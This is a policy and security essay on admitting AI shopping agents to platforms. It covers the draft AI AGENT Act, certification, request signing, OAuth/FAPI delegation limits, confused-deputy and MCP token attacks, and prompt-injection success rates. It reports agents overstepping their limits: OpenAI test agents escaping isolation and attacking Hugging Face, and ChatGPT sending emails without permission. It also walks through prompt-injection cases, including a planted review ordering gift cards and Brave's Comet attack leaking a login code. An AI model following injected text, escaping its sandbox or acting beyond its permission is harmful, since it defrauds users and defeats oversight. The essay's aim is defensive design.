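According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Senator Warner introduced the bill he circulated as a draft in June as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it is now before the Senate Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would make the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, responsible for admitting agents to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. An agent provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use a platform's interface.

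The draft lets the FTC accept registration by self-attestation, in which the provider declares that it meets the terms. The FTC or a certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration, and that clause doesn't require the provider to wait for the result. Maya's agent could finish its 90-day delegation and start a second one before anyone checked the company's claims.

Self-attestation fits badly with the registry's stated purpose. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that admitting only registered agents would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, citing the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Having to fill in a form would be unlikely to deter the people behind such an app. Self-attestation does give the FTC a company name and grounds to penalise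 false statements, which helps against a careless company with a reputation to lose, but it does little against a fraudster who can register again under a new name. A safer rule would let a self-attested agent read information and fill baskets immediately, but not pay until someone had evaluated the provider.

The draft handles certifiers better than the Android measures do. The FTC, not the platform, would recognise certifiers, which would have to publish their standards and reassess agents periodically. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that a single platform or agent provider owned or controlled, or one that earned most of its revenue from a single such company. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the agent meets its legal duties, so anyone alleging a breach would have to produce evidence to overcome that presumption. A provider could still connect without certification,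 but it would be in a weaker position if something went wrong.

The FTC would also write rules for removing providers that breach their duties or whose agents do so. A platform could cut off an agent itself if the provider had not registered, if the customer had withdrawn consent, or if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". A single incident, such as an agent emptying one customer's account, might not count as "repeatedly". The platform might then have to rely on a separate clause that lets it deny access to agents that fail its published security standards.

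The draft's definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent only for themselves. If Maya ran a free agent program on her own laptop, she would have to register with the FTC, keep real-time records of what the agent did and act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". Open banking has no real equivalent. PSD2 gives access to licensed businesses, so someone who writes a program to read their own bank account has no right to connect it to the bank's dedicated interface.

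Including these people in the mandate is the right choice, since otherwise customers could only use agents sold by companies. But the duties make little sense when the agent and the account it could harm belong to the same person. It would be simpler to let Maya register her agent from inside her platform account and to confine the agent to that account, with low spending limits. The platform would need to watch for companies abusing the exemption by telling thousands of customers to register the same commercial product as their own. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as introduced as assuming that consumers will get their agents from outside companies, as most people probably will.

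### What a company's certificate leaves out

Licensing companies works well in open banking because knowing the company is a good way to predict what its software will do. A payment program runs fixed code, so its behaviour changes only when someone rewrites the code.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its language model, on the instructions its provider gives that model (the system prompt), and on the tools it can use. Any of these can change while the provider's name, licence and certificate stay the same. If the provider rents its model from another company, that company may change the model without the provider doing anything.

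A reputable company can also lose control of its own agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a follow-up investigation by METR, an AI evaluation group, found that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Warner cited the incident when he introduced his bill. But OpenAI would pass almost any check of a company's owners, finances and security policy, and these agents did not use an interface that a registry could have closed to them.

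Bologa describes a smaller failure, closer to Maya's situation. A researcher reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT had sent emails from their account without explicit permission after they told it only to "continue". Nobody had broken into the account, and a certificate check would not have revealed a problem.

### When to test an agent again

Certification for agents should therefore apply to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, as well as to the company. The hard part is deciding which changes require a new test. A reasonable starting point would look like this:

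| What has changed | What to test again | When |
|---|---|---|
| The model, including a new version under the same name | Everything | Before customers use it |
| The provider's instructions to the model | A fixed set of automated tests, covering ordinary tasks and known attacks | Before release |
| The tools, for example a new ability to read email | Every task that could combine the new tool with payments or private data | Before the provider turns the tool on |
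| The platform, for example a new kind of message from sellers | Tasks that use the changed part | After the platform gives notice and before the change goes live |
| Nothing | Everything, with newly discovered attacks added | Every six months |
| A serious incident has occurred | The behaviour that failed, and similar cases | Before the agent resumes that kind of task |

The six-month figure is a guess, and open banking offers no evidence for a better one. The periodic test matters even when the agent hasn't changed, because attackers keep finding new text that works against it.

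Even a small new tool deserves attention, because it can create risks when combined with the tools an agent already has. An agent that reads Maya's email but can't spend money is fairly safe, as is one that shops from a list she typed herself. If one agent does both, a stranger can influence what it buys for her by sending her an email.

Having an outside certifier test everything before each change would be too slow. Suppose a provider has a new model ready every eight weeks and each certification takes the full four weeks that the Android decision allows. Its customers would then spend half their time on an old model while its replacement awaited certification. Security fixes would be delayed in the same way.

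The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get advance approval for a plan that describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. They can then make those changes without a new application. A certifier could approve an agent provider's test plan in the same way, receive the results of each test and repeat a sample of the tests without warning. The provider could release urgent security fixes before testing them, as long as it ran the tests within days. A change outside the plan, such as letting a grocery agent manage bank accounts, would need a new certification.

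A pass also means less for an agent than for ordinary software, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. A tester therefore has to run each case many times and report a failure rate. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate in similar cases is below about 1%. For an agent that places a million orders a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 bad orders. The certificate should state the measured rate and the test conditions, including what the prompt injection tests covered, so that a platform can decide how much to rely on it.

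### Verifying which agent is calling

A registry helps a platform only if the platform can match an agent requesting access to a registry entry. Platforms can't do this with the user-agent string, as the dispute over Perplexity's browser showed. The June draft of Warner's bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days to identify or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status.

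Much of the technology already exists. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a method for signing web requests in 2024, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has used it to identify itself to websites since 2025. The method applies the same mathematics as the bank certificates, but to each request instead of the connection.

Maya's agent provider would create a pair of keys, keep the private one and list the public one in the registry. When the agent places an order, the provider's software signs the page address, the time, a random number and a digest of the order, which is a short code calculated from its contents. The platform looks up the public key and checks the signature. If someone has altered the order on the way, the digest no longer matches. If someone has recorded the request and sends it again, the platform detects that the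 random number has already been used or that the signed time is too old. The platform then checks that the registry still lists the provider, and rejects the order if it doesn't.

This is harder when the agent runs on the customer's own device. If the provider hid a single company-wide key in the app, everyone who installed the app would have a copy, and someone would eventually extract it. The provider can avoid this by having each installation create its own key and issuing that key a certificate that lasts, say, one day. Someone who stole the key from one phone could then impersonate only that customer's agent, and only until the next day. The provider could instead sign every request on its own servers, but it would then see everything the customer did.

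Signed requests don't fit easily with Android's screen automation. The assistant uses the supermarket's app as a person would, so the supermarket's server receives the requests from that app. Even if Google has certified the assistant, the supermarket may be unable to tell that an assistant is using the app. Android could solve this by attaching a signed note to the app's session that names the assistant and its certificate.

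The signature should also cover a version number for the agent's combination of model, instructions and tools. If version 41 of Maya's agent began ordering six jars of coffee for everyone, the platform could block that version without affecting customers on version 40. However, the provider reports the version number itself, and the signature proves who sent the request, not which model produced it. A provider could therefore quietly switch to a cheaper model and keep signing as version 40. Certifiers can check for this by placing test orders through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results with those from the version they approved.

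## Delegating limited authority and preventing confused-deputy attacks

After a platform identifies an agent, it still has to know what the customer has allowed that agent to do. Open banking handles this with OAuth, a widely used protocol that gives one company limited access to a customer's account at another without sharing the password. Most of OAuth carries over to agents. The harder problems begin when one program acts for many customers or passes work to other agents, because one person's authority can then be used for someone else.

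### How a provider gets an access token

Suppose Maya connects a budgeting app to her bank. The exchange goes like this:

1. The app's server tells the bank what data it wants to read. The bank stores the request and gives it a reference number.
2. The app sends Maya's phone to the bank's own app or website, along with the reference number.
3. Maya logs in there, so her password never reaches the budgeting app.
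4. The bank shows her which company is asking and what it wants, and she approves.
5. The bank sends her phone back to the budgeting app with a one-time code.
6. The app's server sends the code to the bank over a direct connection, proves its own identity and receives an access token.
7. The server attaches the token to every later request, and the bank checks that the token covers what the app is asking for.

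In step 5, the bank sends a code through Maya's phone instead of the token itself, because anything sent that way can end up in a browser history or a log. A code is much less useful to a thief than a token, since the bank exchanges it only with the company Maya approved.

The bank usually also issues a longer-lasting refresh token, which is used only to get new access tokens. Each access token can then expire within minutes without Maya having to log in again.

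### What the stricter financial profile adds

OAuth leaves developers many choices, and some of them are unsafe. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, therefore wrote a stricter version for finance called FAPI. UK open banking grew up on an earlier edition. The current one, by Fett, Tonge and Heenan (2025), in *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile*, adds or tightens these protections:

| Requirement | How it works | What it stops |
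|---|---|---|
| Pushed requests | The provider sends its request straight to the bank. The customer's browser carries only the provider's identifier and a reference that expires within ten minutes. | Someone changing the request in the browser, for example to send the code to a different address |
| A fresh secret for each login (PKCE) | The provider invents a secret, sends the bank a scrambled version, and reveals the original when it exchanges the code. | A thief redeeming a stolen code, even by feeding it into their own session with the same provider |
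| Short-lived codes | A code works once and lasts at most 60 seconds. | Someone using a code they find later in a log |
| A named issuer | The bank's reply identifies the bank that sent it. | A malicious login server tricking the provider into handing over another bank's code |
| Key-bound tokens | The bank accepts a token only from a caller that holds the matching private key. | A thief using a stolen access token |

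Key-bound tokens matter most for agents. go-oidc-provider's *Sender constraint* notes that with an ordinary token, "whoever has the bytes can call the API", and tokens leak through logs and browser extensions. Under FAPI 2.0, the agent provider has to prove that it holds the private key, either when the two servers connect or by signing a short proof for each request. A thief who copied Maya's token from the provider's database could do neither. The provider should keep the key in separate hardware that signs requests but never releases it. An intruder who controls the provider's server could still have requests signed, but only while they keep that control.

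The short proof covers the address of the request but not its contents, so an attacker who captured a fresh proof and its token might be able to change the amount or the payee. One fix that Fett and colleagues suggest is to sign the whole request. A platform that takes orders from agents should require them to sign their web requests in this way.

FAPI 2.0 also excludes any program that can't keep its key secret, such as an app with the same key in every copy, because the standard's working group knows of no way to make such programs equally secure. An agent on Maya's laptop could qualify if her installation had its own key.

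Researchers have proved mathematically that the FAPI 2.0 design meets its security goals against a defined set of attackers. The proof doesn't cover programming mistakes, and customers can still approve the wrong thing. Fett and colleagues describe a criminal who starts a connection in their own browser and sends the bank's login link to a victim. If the victim approves and the criminal intercepts the bank's reply, the criminal can finish the connection and get into the victim's account. No system that redirects customers between websites can completely prevent this attack.

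### Permissions with amounts and dates

Basic OAuth describes a permission with a short label, called a scope, such as "payments". A scope doesn't have a field for a limit such as £100 per order. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests replaces the label with a structured record that can have fields such as the action, amount and payee.

Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance?* proposes using these records for agents and adding a field for instructions in plain English. In its example, a customer tells an agent to move money to "my savings account with the best interest rate" whenever the current account holds more than £5,000. A bank's server can check whether the balance is above £5,000, but it can't decide whether the best rate includes an account that locks the money up for a year. Nordic APIs accepts that a real record would need more structured fields so that every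 bank enforces it the same way.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) also concludes that plain language is too ambiguous to be the only control. It suggests having a language model translate the user's words into structured rules, which the user then checks. Maya could type "groceries up to £100, delivered home" and let her agent fill in the form. The platform should generate the approval screen from the completed fields, because a compromised agent could describe a £100 limit while requesting £1,000.

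The UK's variable recurring payments already work from a record like this. Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents* requires every consent to set a maximum for each payment and at least one limit for a period of between a day and a year. The end date and the payee are optional. The bank must check each payment against the limits, and *Domestic VRPS* requires it to reject any payment that would exceed them and name the limit in its error message. A faulty or hacked provider therefore can't exceed the limits. It can't raise them either, because the bank must refuse any change to the amounts or dates in an existing consent, so the customer has to log in and approve a new one.

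Under the standard, the parties can count months from the date of the consent or use calendar months. If they use calendar months, the bank reduces the first month's limit in proportion, so a £300 limit that starts on 6 June allows £250 for the rest of June. Both methods reset the limit on a fixed day, so a provider could take £300 on the last day of one period and another £300 the next day.

The UK Payments Initiative, a scheme set up by banks and payment firms, launched recurring payments to businesses and government on 2 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Payment Expert (2026) reports that the first wave covers utilities, rail, government, charities and regulated financial services, which the scheme chose partly for their low fraud risk. E-commerce is in the second wave.

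### Maya's permission record

Maya's platform could store her delegation like this:

```
agent:            her grocery agent, identified by its public key
actions:          search, read_product, edit_basket, place_order
category:         groceries
exclude:          gift_cards, subscriptions
max_per_order:    100.00 GBP, including delivery
max_per_30_days:  300.00 GBP, counted back from each order
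deliver_to:       12 Mill Lane, Leeds
pay_with:         saved card
valid:            2026-12-07 to 2027-03-06
sub_delegation:   no
```

Maya logs in to the platform and approves the record, and the platform issues the agent a token that points to it. The platform then checks every request against the record:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| £60 of groceries to Mill Lane | Accepted |
| A £900 television | Rejected: over £100 and not groceries |
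| £85 of groceries to a different address | Rejected: wrong address |
| An £80 order when the agent has spent £250 in the past 30 days | Rejected: the total would be £330 |
| A request to add an address or read old orders | Rejected: not on the list of actions |
| An order on 7 March 2027 | Rejected: the delegation has expired |
| A valid order sent with a stolen token but without the agent's key | Rejected: wrong caller |
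| Six jars of coffee for £36 to Mill Lane | Accepted |

The 30-day limit caps Maya's loss at £300 in any 30 days, whatever goes wrong with the agent. Before accepting an order, the platform adds up what the agent has spent in the previous 30 days and refuses the order if it would take the total above £300. The platform has to update the total and accept the order in a single step. Otherwise, two £100 orders that arrived together could both get through when only £100 was left. The ban on subscriptions also limits her loss, since a single £15 order could otherwise commit her to payments that continue after March.

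The record contains the full address because anyone who could edit the address book could change which address a label such as "home" refers to. Variable recurring payments also have a field for a delivery address, but the bank uses it to assess risk and can't tell where a parcel goes, so only the platform can enforce a limit on delivery addresses.

The category limit is the weakest because independent sellers describe their own goods, and one could list a gift card as food. The platform should therefore identify gift cards itself rather than rely on the seller's label. The coffee order shows how much harm is possible even within the limits, but that is a separate problem and needs other defences.

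### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

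Customers could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. The operating system checked which program was writing but not whose request the program was carrying out.

Tymshare could have added a check for that one filename, but the compiler would have had the same problem with the next sensitive file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a file that includes the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The compiler would use that capability to write the output and its own to write the statistics. A customer with no right to change the bills would have no capability for them to give the compiler.

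### One connector for many customers

Agents often reach outside services through connectors that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. One company might run a connector between a shopping platform and hundreds of agents. If the platform gives the connector a single client identity, the platform cannot tell those agents apart.

The Model Context Protocol's guide for developers, *Security Best Practices*, explains how a criminal could exploit this. When Maya first connects her agent, the platform leaves a cookie in her browser to remember that she has approved the connector. The criminal registers their own program with the same connector, then gets Maya to click a link that starts a new connection. The platform finds the cookie, skips the approval screen and returns a code to the connector. The connector then sends a code to the criminal's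 address, and the criminal exchanges it for a token that works on Maya's account.

The connector can prevent this by getting Maya's approval itself before it sends her to the platform. MCP requires an approval page that names the program, lists the permissions and shows where the token will go. The connector must also store her approval separately for each program. The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates the automatic registration that the criminal's program used, but connectors that still support it remain exposed.

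The olive oil seller's trick of quoting another customer's number can also work against a connector. If the connector identifies each shopping basket by number alone, anyone who guesses Maya's number can change her order. MCP forbids connectors from treating the number as proof of identity. It recommends storing each basket under both its number and the user's identity, with the identity taken from the verified token. A mandate should require connectors to follow that recommendation, because doing so takes little work and prevents the whole class of attack.

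### A token at the wrong service

Maya's agent might also use a dishonest recipe website that relies on the same login company as the shopping platform. The agent gives the website a token, and the website sends it to the platform. If the platform checks only that the login company issued the token, the website can shop as Maya's agent.

To prevent confused-deputy attacks, each token should name the service it is for. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an agent to name the service when it requests a token, and each service to reject tokens meant for another. A connector must get a separate token to call the platform and may not forward the one it received. This also keeps the platform's logs accurate, because they show the connector as the caller.

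The rule has a gap because a token names the service it is for only if the login server supports that feature. Key-bound tokens would add a second protection, since the recipe website couldn't use them without the agent's private key. FAPI 2.0 requires such tokens, whereas MCP's rules on token theft require secure storage and recommend short lifetimes. A mandate that only required platforms to support MCP would therefore protect customers less than FAPI 2.0 does. The mandate should also require tokens that name their service and are bound to a key.

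### One agent instructing another

Suppose Maya also uses another company's meal planner, which sends her grocery agent a list each week. The planner has no authority to spend her money, but the grocery agent does. If the grocery agent acts on any message in the right format, anyone who can send it a message can place an order, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler to overwrite the billing file.

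South and colleagues argue that agents should verify each other's identity and whom they represent. Otherwise, they warn, an impostor posing as a hospital's agent could submit false claims to an insurer's agent. Maya's grocery agent should likewise check that the message comes from her planner and what she has allowed the planner to do. If she has let it suggest items but not buy them, the grocery agent can add the planner's list to the basket but shouldn't check out solely because the planner asks. This matches Hardy's rule that a program should carry out a request with the requester's authority, not its own. Even a verified message can be unsafe, because a genuine planner may have picked up injected text from a recipe page.

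### Passing authority to a helper

An agent might give part of its job to another agent, such as a specialist that finds the cheapest cheese and orders it. If the grocery agent shared its own token and key, the platform couldn't tell the two agents apart, and Maya couldn't cut off one without the other. The grocery agent can instead use token exchange, an OAuth extension published in 2020, to swap its token for a new one that names both agents and allows less, perhaps a single £20 order today.

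The helper's authority should never exceed the agent's, and its spending has to count towards the same £300. If the grocery agent could create three helpers, each with a separate £300 limit, Maya could lose £1,200 in a month across all four. Her current record prevents this by forbidding sub-delegation, a sensible default for a weekly shop.

The U.S. Senate's June draft of the AI AGENT Act would prohibit an agent from transferring its authority to another company's agent or AI system without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The recipient would take on the same duties to the user. That is a good rule for a helper that can spend money, but it is less clear how it applies to a rented language model, which holds no token but chooses every action the agent takes. If renting a model counts as transferring authority, Maya would have to approve the model's supplier, and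 probably approve again whenever the supplier changed. If it doesn't count, the supplier would owe her no duties under this clause.

FDX, which writes standards for financial data sharing in North America, describes a similar gap in banking. In its paper *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), an app sends a customer's transactions to a model supplier that has no agreement with the bank. The simplest solution is to hold the agent provider responsible for its model supplier, as for any other subcontractor, and to ask for the user's approval only when a helper gets authority of its own.

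### Cancelling a delegation

Open Banking UK's design guidelines show that a customer can cancel a variable recurring payment either with the provider or at the bank. Open Banking Limited's customer research found that people want cancellation to work in "real time", and its standards let a provider notify the bank immediately. For agents, the ability to cancel access on the platform matters more, because it works even if the agent or its provider has been compromised.

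Some tokens keep working for a while after the customer cancels. A self-contained token includes its permissions and the issuer's signature, so a server can check it quickly without looking anything up, but that check won't show that Maya cancelled a minute ago. FAPI 2.0 requires servers to check whether a token has been revoked. Maya's platform already has to look up her record at each order to add up her spending, so it can check for a cancellation at the same time with almost no extra work. It could let product searches continue until the token expires a few minutes later, since they cost her nothing.

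Cancelling an agent's access must also end the refresh token and any helper's token, and Fett and colleagues recommend recording which credentials belong together so that this can be done. Cancelling won't stop a delivery that is already on its way or erase what the agent has learned. FDX gives the example of an agent that has incorporated six months of transactions into its stored memory, where they are harder to find and delete than rows in a database.

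Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, lists a "kill-switch" for withdrawing consent among the technical standards that the bill needs but that don't yet exist. That is too pessimistic about access to a platform, since banks can already end a provider's access without the provider's cooperation. A more basic weakness is that, under the June draft, a platform "may" deny an agent access after the customer has withdrawn consent. The word should be "must", although the FTC's rules on revocation could correct this.

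An agent can also keep renewing a delegation that the customer has forgotten. FDX imagines an assistant that renews an app's access to a bank account each time it expires, then approves the app's request to see investment accounts. Three years after the original instruction, no one has checked with the customer. A mandate should forbid agents from renewing or widening any delegation, including their own. The platform should ask for a fingerprint or something equally hard for software to supply, because an agent operating Maya's phone could press an "approve" button itself.

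Nordic APIs objects that sending people back to their bank to log in creates too much friction for agents. It suggests sending the approval request straight to the customer's phone instead, where the customer would still have to approve it. Maya would do this by scanning her fingerprint once every 90 days.

### Signed delegation credentials

Maya's record works on only one platform, so she would have to set up five records for her agent to compare five shops. South and colleagues propose a delegation she could use across platforms, made of three linked tokens. An ID token from a login company identifies Maya, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. Maya then signs a delegation token that refers to both and sets out the agent's limits, the expiry date and where to check whether she has cancelled it. Any shop that trusts the login company can verify all three.

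Maya's signature would be useful in a dispute, because neither the shop nor the agent provider could invent a delegation she never made. But a portable credential can't enforce a budget. If hers allowed £300 a month, the agent could spend £300 at each of five shops, £1,500 in total, and no shop would know about the other purchases. Maya's bank could track the total. The UK standard allows a variable recurring payment consent without a fixed payee, so a single £300 limit could cover all five shops. The shops would still have to enforce the address and the category.

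The credentials also raise a privacy problem, because the login company could learn where Maya's agent shops. South and colleagues discuss an alternative format that reveals less, but it would need more work to support features such as revocation at scale. They leave for later research how reliably a language model can turn a user's words into structured rules.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act calls for NIST standards that would also cover "scope-limited and revocable delegation credentials". The UK's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework for AI agents in finance that covers identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

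### Access "on the same terms as a user"

Open banking limits providers to a short list of actions. Santander's UK payments interface, for example, covers standing orders, international payments, files of payments and variable recurring payments. A provider can't use open banking to change a customer's password or home address, even if the customer is willing.

The draft AI AGENT Act takes the opposite approach. It would let users appoint an agent to manage their online interactions, purchases, content and account settings "on the same terms as a user", and would require platforms to provide interfaces for all of these tasks. An agent that cancels unwanted subscriptions or finds a hidden privacy setting may be worth more to Maya than one that buys her coffee, but a platform that wrote its own short list of permitted functions would probably leave those out. The "same terms" wording could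 also stop a shop from charging agents higher prices than it charges people.

Access to account settings is dangerous because an agent can use it to undo every other limit. An agent that can change Maya's recovery email can reset her password and take over the account. If it can approve other agents, it can give one of them the powers she withheld from it. If it can edit the record that contains her £100 limit, it can raise or remove that limit.

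The draft defines an agent's authority as "scope-limited", and the FTC may restrict the scope of access in particular commercial settings. But the draft doesn't clearly require a platform to let Maya choose a £100 limit or to enforce one, so a platform could offer only full access or none. That would push cautious customers towards the platform's own assistant.

The final law should keep the broad right of access but have each user decide how much of it an agent gets. The interface would cover almost everything a person can do on the platform, but the platform would have to hold each agent to the actions and limits its user had approved. The FTC should reserve a few actions for the user alone: changing login or recovery details, approving agents, and raising an agent's limits. Agents could be allowed to add a delivery address or payment card, provided that no agent could use it under an existing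 delegation until the user had approved it.

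## Limiting the damage from prompt injection

On 7 December 2026, the first day of Maya's delegation, her agent searches for oat milk and reads the reviews of the cheapest carton. One review, written by a criminal, is mostly ordinary praise but includes instructions for shopping assistants to buy three £95 gift cards and send them to the criminal's email address. The agent places the three orders.

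Suppose Maya had set limits only on money, dates and the delivery address. The platform would check the orders like this:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did a registered provider sign the request? | Yes |
| Is the token valid, and does the caller hold the matching key? | Yes |
| Is each order within £100? | Yes, each costs £95 |
| Is the 30-day total within £300? | Yes, it reaches £285 |
| Is the parcel going to 12 Mill Lane? | There is no parcel, because gift cards arrive by email |
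| Is the delegation still running? | Yes |

The platform accepts all three orders, and the criminal gets £285 in codes that are easy to spend or resell.

Every check worked as designed. The token shows that the request came from the agent Maya approved, and the certificate shows that its provider met the conditions for entry. Neither shows why the agent tried to get gift cards. An agent from a scrupulous provider that had never lost a key would have sent the same three requests.

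A limit on product categories stops the attack. Maya's actual record allows only groceries and excludes gift cards, so the platform rejects the orders whatever the agent has read, as long as the platform itself decides what counts as a gift card. The address limit also needs fixing, because an emailed gift card has no delivery address to check. A platform should reject any order to which it can't apply all of the customer's limits, so that an emailed gift card fails the rule that everything goes to 12 Mill Lane.

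The category and address limits also reduce the number of people who can profit from an injected instruction. The agent can now only buy groceries for delivery to Maya's address, so a stranger gains nothing. A dishonest seller, like the one with the six jars of coffee, can still profit, but the platform knows who its sellers are, handles their payments and can close their accounts.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

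Before text reaches a language model, software breaks it into short pieces called tokens. Maya's shopping list and the product reviews become "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining prompt injection*). The model computes its next output from the whole sequence, so a stranger's review can affect the result in the same way as Maya's own words.

Databases once had a similar problem. A criminal could type a database command into a website's search box, and poorly written software would paste it into its own command and run both. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the search term separately, so that the database never interprets the search term as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, because a model has to interpret a review to use it.

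Developers put markers around the different parts of the sequence and train models to give the user's words priority over text from web pages, which helps a great deal. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples to respect them, so it can still fail to do so when the text is unfamiliar. In an essay that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

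A developer can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or email, because an agent has to follow some of them. For example, a checkout page may tell customers to choose a delivery slot before paying, or Maya may ask her agent to buy whatever her sister's email asks for. Whether the agent should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what Maya wanted, and the model has to work out both from the text.

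Injected text can also keep affecting an agent after it leaves the page where it read the text. Schneier and Raghavan point out that when a model summarises its earlier work, the summary can include the injection. If Maya's agent keeps notes from one week to the next, an injection in a review it read in December could affect an order in February.

Models have become much harder to fool, but OpenAI has said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, according to the security writer Zeltser. Whoever writes a mandate should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed.

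### A demonstration on a consumer browser

In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a demonstration of a prompt injection attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. A user asked Comet's assistant to summarise a Reddit discussion in which one comment contained hidden instructions. The assistant followed them, read a one-time login code in the user's email and posted it in a reply on Reddit, where the attacker could collect it. Brave had reported the flaw to Perplexity before publishing, and found the first fixes incomplete.

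The user had asked only for a summary. The attack worked because the same assistant could read a stranger's comment, open private email and write on a public website.

Platforms' own assistants can be vulnerable too. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Rein Security, a security company, found a series of flaws in a major retailer's assistant that could let attackers bypass its security controls. Rein has a commercial interest in such findings, but requiring tests only of outside agents would still mislead customers about which assistant is safer.

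### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for prompt injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 alone range from 0% to 57%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how well the attacker has prepared, how many tries the test allows and whether the product's safeguards are on.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The attackers could see how a model responded and try again. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on several companies' models and in about half of the 41 scenarios.

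Gray Swan, the AI security company that runs these competitions, turns the best attacks into a fixed benchmark. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 of these attacks, covering 37 scenarios. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try per scenario and 1.0% with 15 tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an 8.5% success rate with 15 tries on a nearly identical set, down from 27.0% for the company's previous model.

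These figures, including the 1.0% for Fable 5.1, make the models look more resistant than they are, because the attackers wrote the attacks for other models. Anthropic acknowledges that models do worse on the benchmark when they were targets in the competitions, and it leaves those models out of its results.

Anthropic's browser test is closer to what Maya's agent does. It places attacks in 110 simulated environments, where they appear in screenshots or in the text of pages. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on two additional programs, one that checks incoming text for injected instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. But this test also reused attacks, which Anthropic had developed against an older model.

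The highest figure comes from a coding test with attack software that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios. The software had 200 tries at each scenario. The program that checks incoming text reduced the share of successful tries from 56.87% to 12.80%, but at least one try still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

That result is less alarming for a grocery agent for two reasons. A real criminal rarely gets to practise on the exact task and then try 200 times unnoticed. Also, Anthropic's product had sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate filter for hacking content had flagged them, and every successful attack came through that model. The filter would probably flag far fewer grocery requests.

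| Test | Were the attacks tailored to the test? | Tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition, 13 models | Yes, by people who could see the responses | 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 | No, saved attacks on other models | 1 per scenario | 0.1% |
| The same | No | 15 per scenario | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra | No, saved attacks | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
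| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Fable 5.1 | No, attacks written for an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64%, or 0% with both safeguards |
| Coding test, Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes, by software trained on the same scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87%, or 12.80% with the text check |

The rows with several tries use different measures. The Gray Swan benchmark gives the chance that at least one of 15 tries works, while the browser and coding tests give the share of all tries that worked.

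Better attackers are likely to raise the low figures. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts. They tested it on several open models and on four versions of Google's Gemini, with the safeguards outside the Gemini models turned off. All the models, including some that had done well on public benchmarks, became significantly less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, so they had little commercial reason to exaggerate Gemini's weakness.

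The provider's choice of model also affects how often attacks succeed. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested five models on writing compliance paperwork from documents containing injected text. On average, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old open model. A provider that switched Maya's agent to a cheaper model without disclosing it could make the agent far easier to fool.

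An attack can also do harm when the agent doesn't carry out the injected instruction, because the agent may fail to finish the user's task. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, counts an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised. It also measures task completion, which fell from 77.5% to 62.6% for GPT-4o-mini when the material contained attacks.

### What repeated exposure does to a low rate

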